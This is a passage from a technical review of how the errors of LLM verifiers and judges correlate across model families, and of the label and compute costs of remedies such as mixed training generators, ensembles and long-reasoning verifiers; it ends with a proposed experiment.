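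Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

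Random choice is a lenient baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two models that learned nothing from each other could still choose the same one. The cause of the agreement matters little for an ensemble, though, since the vote fails either way.

This measure doesn't work for verdicts, because two verifiers that misjudge a solution necessarily give the same wrong verdict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that does:

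similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is the rate at which two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two verifiers that are each 80% accurate would be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of solutions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 12% of solutions instead of 4%. With equal accuracies and yes-or-no verdicts, this similarity equals the correlation ρ above. The full version, called CAPA, uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

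Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were clearly more similar to each other. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Both studies mostly used multiple-choice questions and models now more than a year old, so they provide little evidence about verifiers trained to check steps. If the trend also holds for such verifiers, making each ensemble member more capable would reduce total errors but make the remaining ones harder to remove by voting.

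### When the verifier resembles the generator

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

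Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this bias with 37 models as generators and prompted verifiers on nine kinds of task. They measure the benefit of a verifier as

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

Suppose a generator is right on 60 of 100 problems, and a verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted solutions are correct, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the generator's 60%. If a verifier more similar to the generator accepts 24 of the wrong solutions, only 69% of the accepted solutions are correct, and the gain falls to 9 points.

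For the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gains from verification were largest when the generator came from another family, smaller within the family, and minimal when a model checked its own solutions. Across pairs of models, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions to the same problems resembled the generator's. In the cross-family pairs, the gain also fell significantly as the resemblance grew.

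Part of the difference between families may come from the generators' strength. A Qwen3 verifier checks solutions from strong generators in its own family and from many weaker ones outside it. Weaker generators leave more room for improvement, and Zhou and colleagues found that the errors these generators make are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company makes both.

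Their results concern one verifier at a time, but they suggest that how much the mistakes of an ensemble's verifiers overlap depends on the generator. Three verifiers built on Llama models may make fairly different mistakes on Qwen solutions but all accept the same errors when the generator is another Llama model. Building the verifiers on different base models helps, because no single generator is likely to resemble them all.

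### What correlated verifiers still add

In direct measurements, judges on a panel tended to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Correlation was only slightly higher within families (0.44) than across them (0.39), and it rose to 0.46 when the judges reasoned step by step.

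The reference answers in that test were the majority answers of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

For mathematics, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reuses the verdicts of eight prompted judges from the data released with Weaver. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepts 93.1% of correct solutions and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls raises these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%. Balanced accuracy is about 71% in both cases, so the eight extra calls did not improve it. If the calls erred independently, the majority would accept more than 99.9% of the correct solutions. Evidently, most of the judges reject some of the same correct solutions.

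An ensemble can be useful even if it is equivalent to far fewer independent verifiers than it contains. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of its members. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

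Kohli's panel scored 0.2 points above its best member on one dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points below it on two others. But the best member may change with the generator, and an ensemble that reliably beats its average member is still useful when nobody knows which member to trust.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) shows that an ensemble's measured gain depends on what it is compared with. Its ensembles of trained verifiers from a single family beat their average member by 1.2 to 2.6 points when choosing among 8 solutions. With 16 solutions, the best simple ensemble beat the best single verifier by 1.2 points, though the developers had already used that test set for other decisions.

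### Choosing members that fail differently

Choosing an ensemble's members for low error correlation risks favouring bad verifiers. A verifier that guesses at random has no correlation with any other, but adding it makes the vote worse. When Chen tried every trio from a pool of 15 models on MMLU Pro, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

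Variety did help once Chen matched the models for accuracy. Chen compared three answers from different models (error correlation 0.42) with three from the single best model (0.80). The answers from different models did better by 2.7 points on average, and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH500, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

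*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a related method to score candidate ensembles of vision-language models by how rarely their members fail together, though those models answer questions about images rather than judge solutions. Kohli used the correlations to weight the judges' votes. This closed about a fifth of the gap to what independent judges would achieve on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset. A correlation estimated from one set of items may be too unstable to rely on for others, and a new generator makes this worse.

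### Measuring correlation on held-out generators

None of these studies compares how strongly trained verifiers' errors correlate on seen and held-out generators. That comparison would settle how much an ensemble can help with the generator gap. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which analyses series of checks that share blind spots, claims that nobody had measured the correlation of such checks on any real generator-verifier pair.

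The experiment would need several verifiers with known training generators, and labelled solutions to the same problems from both those generators and held-out ones. If the correlation between five verifiers' errors rose from 0.4 on seen generators to 0.8 on held-out ones, the ensemble would be equivalent to 1.2 independent verifiers instead of 1.9, and would lose most of its benefit on the solutions it was meant for. If the correlation stayed at 0.4 or fell, averaging would help at least as much as before, and disagreement would remain a usable warning. Testing ensembles whose members differ in seed, base model or training generators would also show which of these differences keeps the correlation from rising on held-out generators.

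Researchers should calculate the correlation between verifiers' errors separately for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose two verifiers accept every correct solution and, independently, 40% of the wrong ones. If half of a generator's solutions are wrong, the correlation over the whole set is 0.25, because both verifiers err only on wrong solutions. If a stronger generator gets only 10% wrong, the correlation is 0.375, although the verifiers behave as before. Among the wrong solutions alone, the correlation is zero in both cases.

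The share of incorrect solutions that every verifier in the ensemble accepts also needs to be measured, and this takes more labels. If the share is around 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 450 labelled incorrect solutions per generator. ProcessBench would be adequate for a first attempt with existing PRMs, but it has fewer than 300 solutions per generator on average, including the correct ones.

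## What each remedy gains for the same labels and compute

Most of the gains described so far took extra labels or compute. AURORA drew on five generators, but it also used a 72-billion-parameter model to judge every solution several times, and Weaver ran 33 verifiers. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether the same labels and compute would have produced a larger gain if used another way. Pooling, altered solutions and better labels take more resources to prepare a verifier, whereas ensembles take more compute each time a solution is checked.

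### The cost of a training mixture

With G generators, the training data costs

data cost = n₁(s₁ + l₁) + n₂(s₂ + l₂) + … + n_G(s_G + l_G),

where n is the number of solutions from a generator, s is the cost of sampling one of them, and l is the cost of labelling it.

Suppose a developer can label 100,000 solutions. Taking 20,000 from each of five generators uses the same number of labels as taking all 100,000 from one. Taking 100,000 from each of the five requires five times as many labels, and if the resulting verifier performs better, the reason may be the larger dataset rather than the mix of generators.

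In Duan and colleagues' work, solutions by the Qwen2.5-Math models averaged 625 tokens, and QwQ-32B wrote 1,920 tokens to judge one. At those rates, 100,000 labelled solutions take about 255 million generated tokens, whether they come from one generator or are split among five that write at similar length. A full set of 100,000 from each of the five takes 1.27 billion. If one of the five were a reasoning model that wrote 8,000 tokens per solution, the split pool would take 58% more tokens than the single-generator one, before counting the longer judgments.

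For coding agents, sampling can easily take more compute than labelling. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, about three-quarters of the trajectories were between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long, while the labels came from running tests. They collected over 400,000 trajectories to get about 100,000 usable ones, since many attempts failed, stopped early or contained faulty tool calls. The n in the formula must therefore count every solution sampled, which was about four for each one they kept.

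Balancing labels within each generator similarly requires extra sampling. To keep 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions from a generator that is right 90% of the time, a developer has to sample about 100,000. With a generator that is right half the time, 20,000 are enough. The developer can limit the labeling expense by checking final answers first and buying step labels only for the solutions to be kept.

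The 100,000 labels can cover 100,000 problems with one solution each, or 20,000 problems with one solution from each of five generators. Duan and colleagues report an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench after training on one solution to each of 100,000 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K, which has several times as many solutions but at most 12,000 problems, scored 57.5. They conclude that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels.

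That comparison is loose because the generators and labellers also differ, but it is still a reason to spread the generators across different problems instead of having all five answer the same ones. A verifier that learns from pairs can't spread its solutions as widely, since it needs a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem.

### The price of a label

The next table uses Duan and colleagues' averages, which also include 8.8 steps per solution. They assume that continuations average half the length of a full solution, because those that start from later steps are shorter. The human figure comes from Yang and colleagues' estimate of 1,200 hours for checking about 21,000 proofs, so it is only a rough guide to other tasks.

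| Source of the label | Generated tokens per solution | Cost of 100,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the final answer | almost none | almost none |
| One judgment by a model | 1,920 | 192 million tokens |
| Four judgments by a model | 7,680 | 768 million tokens |
| Eight continuations from each step | 22,100 | 2.2 billion tokens |
| Continuations plus one judgment | 24,000 | 2.4 billion tokens |
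| Human checking | none | about 5,700 hours |

The tokens needed for 100,000 judge labels would produce rollout labels for fewer than 9,000 solutions. Token counts overstate the difference in compute when the model writing the rollouts is smaller than the judge. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes the continuations and a 32-billion-parameter model judges, rollouts use 11.5 times the tokens but only about 2.5 times the compute. With a 72-billion-parameter judge that wrote equally long judgments, the two methods would take about the same compute.

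That last case is close to the Qwen team's controlled comparison, in which judge labels beat rollout labels by 6.4 F1 points on the same solutions. Better labels therefore don't have to require more compute. Answer checking uses far less compute than judging or rollouts, but it gives no step labels.

Altering a solution can save the compute needed to label a new one, depending on how the developer checks the result. Rewriting a solution takes about 625 tokens, the same as sampling a new one. If a judge then reads every rewrite to confirm that its label still holds, the total is 2,545 tokens, exactly what a new solution with its own judge label takes, so altering saves nothing over sampling from another generator.

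Checking one rewrite in ten lowers the average to about 820 tokens but risks letting faulty rewrites through. The saving is much larger when people supply the original labels, or when a program makes the change and guarantees the label.

### Paying at every verdict

An ensemble of existing verifiers needs few or no new labels, but each member has to judge every solution. If compute is proportional to model size and to the number of tokens read or written, one label from a 32-billion-parameter judge takes about as much compute as 19 verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Expanding from one PRM to five adds four verdicts per solution, so after roughly 465,000 solutions the ensemble has used more extra compute than 100,000 new labels would have taken.

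Best-of-64 reaches that number after about 7,300 problems. Reinforcement learning can pass it in a single run, since the full recipe in *Aletheia* generates about 800,000 responses over 781 training steps. But for a verifier that judges a few thousand solutions in total, the ensemble clearly uses less compute. Distilling the ensemble, as in Weaver, brings the compute back down to that of a single verdict, but the ensemble must first label a training set.

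Sending only doubtful solutions to a stronger judge falls in between, because the compute it uses depends on how many solutions it sends. Active learning needs extra compute that is easy to overlook, since the verifier has to score the whole unlabelled pool before the developer can choose which solutions to label.

### What ActPRM's token savings measure

Duan and colleagues used these averages to compare ActPRM, which collects labels only for uncertain solutions, with two other PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They estimate that labelling required generating over 2³⁴ tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and over 2³² for AURORA's PRM. The table gives the totals from their formulas.

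| PRM | Solutions assumed | Labels assumed per solution | Tokens | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 860,000 | eight continuations per step, one judgment | 20.7 billion | 73.5 |
| AURORA | 690,000 | four judgments | 5.3 billion | 74.3 |
| ActPRM | 624,000 | one judgment | 1.2 billion | 75.0 |

The ActPRM paper puts ActPRM's compute at 6% of the Qwen PRM's and 20% of AURORA's, though its own numbers give 23% for AURORA. The AURORA figure assumes four judging prompts, but Tan and colleagues describe three. Both figures also leave out the compute for sampling solutions, and ActPRM needed about 1.16 million solutions to find 624,000 worth labelling. Using three prompts and including sampling raises the AURORA figure to 44%. However, AURORA ran each prompt several times and took the majority result, which would lower the figure again.

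The saving over the Qwen PRM is probably larger than the figure suggests, because the released model's pool held at least 3 million solutions, not 860,000. If the team labelled all of them both ways, ActPRM used less than 2% as many tokens. This saving is large on any reasonable count, but the saving over AURORA is less certain.

These numbers don't isolate the value of varied generators. ActPRM scored slightly higher than AURORA with fewer generators and less money, but other differences between them could explain that result. ActPRM's labels came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that scores 81.6 on ProcessBench by itself, while AURORA's came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. ActPRM also selected which solutions to label. Unlike AURORA's PRM, it was trained only to find the first error, which is what ProcessBench tests.

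A lead of 0.7 points is small next to those differences, and ActPRM has no lead over the Qwen PRM on *PRMBench*, where both score 65.5. Duan and colleagues also continued training the Qwen PRM on ActPRM's labelled solutions, which raised its ProcessBench score from 73.5 to 76.0 without any generators from a new family. This may be the most useful result for budgeting. It shows that more labels of the right kind can still help a strong PRM, but the experiment didn't include a matching set of solutions from other families for comparison.

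### The cost of long reasoning

Unusually, Venkatkrishna and colleagues report training costs in dollars. In their full recipe, the verifier generates 16 new judgments of each list of programs during training and learns from which ones were right. In the offline recipe, they sample the judgments beforehand and train the verifier on fixed pairs of right and wrong ones. Both recipes use long reasoning.

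At 14 billion parameters, the full recipe costs $36.99 per training step and the offline recipe $7.09, including the cost of making its dataset. Every run has 781 steps, so the totals are about $28,900 and $5,500. These figures are based on a price of $10.60 per hour for each H200 GPU. At a lower price, the full recipe would still cost about five times as much as the offline recipe.

The reduced verifier loses 8.2 points of accuracy when it moves from the training generators to stronger ones, while the full version loses 4.4. It is 5.5 points less accurate than the full version on the training generators and 9.3 points less accurate on the stronger ones, where it scores 74.4%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore recommend using the full recipe only when a developer needs peak accuracy and expects stronger generators or misleading programs.

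A larger verifier trained with the cheaper recipe can still score higher for less money. The 14-billion-parameter offline verifier beats the 7-billion-parameter verifier trained with the full recipe on the stronger generators, 74.4% to 67.3%, at less than half the training cost. It also costs less to train than the 14-billion-parameter verifier with short reasoning, which costs $9.46 per step and scores 55.1%. The offline recipe doesn't work for very small models, though. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier gave a readable answer in only 43% of cases.

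Most of the offline cost seems to be the dataset, because even the 1.5-billion-parameter run comes to about $4,600. One dataset served all three model sizes, so a developer who trains several verifiers can spread that expense across them. None of these figures includes the cost of running the verifier. A verdict with long reasoning can take thousands of generated tokens, whereas an ordinary PRM scores the solution without generating any text.

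### Mixing generators for software agents

Shum and colleagues come closest to a direct test of pooling. They trained verifiers on trajectories from either the Qwen3-Coder model under test, Claude Sonnet 4, or a mixture of both. The table gives results for both Qwen3-Coder models on SWE-bench Verified. A lower calibration error is better.

| Generator tested | Training trajectories | AUROC | Calibration error | Issues resolved, best of 32 (%) |
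|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | same model | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Claude only | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | mixed | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | same model | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Claude only | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | mixed | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2 |

The mixture improves AUROC by about 0.02 for both generators. In best-of-32, it gains one point with Flash and loses 0.8 points with Max compared with training on the same model. These are differences of five and four issues out of 500, which could easily be noise. Shum and colleagues conclude that mixing helps the verifier generalise, but the mixture includes data from the generator under test, so the results don't show how the verifier would do on a generator left out of the mixture.

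The rows for Claude alone are more informative about unfamiliar generators because the training data excludes the whole Qwen family. The verifier still does almost as well as one trained on the tested model's own trajectories. It loses only 0.4 points in best-of-32 with either generator, and its AUROC hardly changes. The generator gap is so small that pooling could gain little by closing it. The gap may be small because the verifier was built on a Qwen3 model, which may handle Qwen trajectories well whatever its training data. It may also be small because tool output and test results look much the same whichever agent produced them.

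The source of the software issues mattered more than the source of the trajectories. When the researchers used one dataset of issues at a time, AUROC varied by 0.038 across datasets for each generator. SWE-rebench was the best dataset, and adding two others to it did not improve AUROC or best-of-32. A developer who can vary only one of the two sources might do better to look for good issues.

Shum and colleagues don't say whether the three sets of trajectories were the same size. The two early verifiers that did equally well in best-of-N but behaved differently in reinforcement learning each had 20,000 training examples. The one that did better in reinforcement learning used mixed generators, mixed issue datasets and two successes to each failure. The other used Claude trajectories, one issue dataset and four failures to each success.

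The label count is fixed in this comparison, but three other things change. In separate ablations, changing the ratio of successes to failures from 1:4 to 2:1 improved AUROC by less than 0.02, and mixing generators improved it by less than 0.03. The sum of these gains is well below the 0.095 difference between the two verifiers. The changes may reinforce each other, or their effects may be larger with only 20,000 examples.

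### Other evidence at a fixed budget

For mathematics, Tan and colleagues' main ablations of AURORA vary the judging prompts and the use of reference answers but keep the same five generators. The tests of Math-Rev and AceMath also don't vary the generators.

For code, Venkatkrishna and colleagues changed the training mixture for their smallest verifier, but they added only larger models from the same four families, so this didn't test family variety either.

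In *AutoPyVerifier*, rule-based Python verifiers learned from one generator often transferred to others. But the experiment didn't compare them with verifiers learned from the same number of examples drawn from several generators.

None of these experiments trains verifiers on different numbers of families with the same number of labels, then tests them on a family absent from every training set. The Claude-only verifier comes closest because it has a whole family held out, but there is no multi-family verifier to compare it with.

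### The remedies side by side

The next table gives the most relevant measured result for each remedy. The gains come from different tasks and scales, so they can't be compared with each other. "Not measured" means no separate result was reported for held-out generators.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Kind of hold-out | Gain | Added labels | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed generators | Shum and colleagues | not measured for the mixture | about 0.02 AUROC; best-of-32 up 1.0 or down 0.8 points | not reported | not reported |
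| Paraphrases with a consistency loss | Wu and colleagues | not measured | 3.2 points on altered mathematics and code, with a loss of 1.7 on the originals | none | writing and scoring the paraphrases |
| Inserted errors | Mohsin and colleagues | repairs by independent systems | 23 points more wrong patches rejected | test results for the altered patches | making and testing the patches |
| Ensemble | Lifshitz and colleagues | not measured, since the choice of members used all eight generators | 3.1 points over majority voting | validation problems with known answers | up to 20 verdicts per solution |
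| Withholding verdicts | Jung and colleagues | a separate group of chatbots | target agreement met more than 90% of the time | a few hundred | up to five prompts per case, plus stronger judges |
| Labelling uncertain solutions | Duan and colleagues | not measured | 3.3 F1 points over random choice | none; half as many as the full set | scoring the unlabelled pool |
| Judge labels instead of rollouts | Zhang and colleagues | not measured | 6.4 F1 points | none | similar or less, by the estimate above |
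| Long reasoning | Venkatkrishna and colleagues | larger models from the same families | 28.5 points at 14 billion parameters | none | 3.9 times the training cost, and longer verdicts |

Long reasoning produces the largest gain on generators outside the training pool and needs no extra labels, though part of the gain may come from the verifiers' earlier training. Inserted errors also produce a large gain on outside systems, but only for a coding agent that runs tests. The row for mixed generators is the least satisfactory, given how often developers pool generators.

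### An experiment that would decide

An experiment with nine model families would be enough to show whether training on more families improves a verifier when the total number of labels is fixed. Researchers would train verifiers on one, two, four or eight families, using 100,000 labels for each verifier, so the number per family would fall from 100,000 to 12,500. They would then test each verifier on the families left out of its training.

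Leaving out each family in turn gives nine training sets of eight families. Each smaller size should also have nine sets, with every family appearing equally often. Otherwise a two-family verifier might do well only because one of its families happened to resemble the test generator. With three random seeds for each set, the experiment needs 108 training runs.

The single-family verifiers also provide a reference point that most existing studies lack. Testing one on its own family shows how well a verifier can judge familiar solutions, so the researchers can calculate a generator gap on the same test set. They should also run the untrained base model to see which families are harder to judge.

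Every set should use the same problems, the same number of solutions per problem, and equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each family. Matching the difficulty of the errors will be harder, since strong generators make subtler errors. Families also overlap when a model from one family is trained on another family's outputs, as with the Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it is best to leave such models out.

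The test labels should come from people or a reliable program. If the judge that labelled the training data also labelled the test, the verifier would get credit for copying the judge's mistakes. With 1,000 test solutions per family and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points for one family and 0.4 points across all nine. That is precise enough to detect an average gain of two points, though variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

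The experiment is practical with ordinary verifiers. It needs only 900,000 labelled training solutions because the larger mixtures can reuse the single-family data. Sampling these solutions and labelling each one once with a judge would take about 2.3 billion tokens, not counting solutions discarded during balancing. That is less than half of what Duan and colleagues estimate for AURORA. Training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 100,000 short solutions should take only a few GPU-hours. The 108 runs would cost about $600,000 with long-reasoning verifiers at *Aletheia*'s offline price, so it makes sense to start with ordinary verifiers.

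Training some single-family verifiers on 200,000 and 400,000 labels would show roughly how many labels variety saves. If a single-family verifier needed 400,000 labels to do as well on unseen families as the eight-family verifier did with 100,000, variety would save about 300,000 labels. If 200,000 were enough, a developer could double the labels from one family instead of running eight generators.

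The same data could also be used to compare pooling with an ensemble. Eight verifiers, each trained on 12,500 solutions from a different family, together use the same labels as one verifier trained on all eight families. Averaging their scores takes eight times as much compute per verdict, so the ensemble would have to be clearly better on the left-out family to justify its use.
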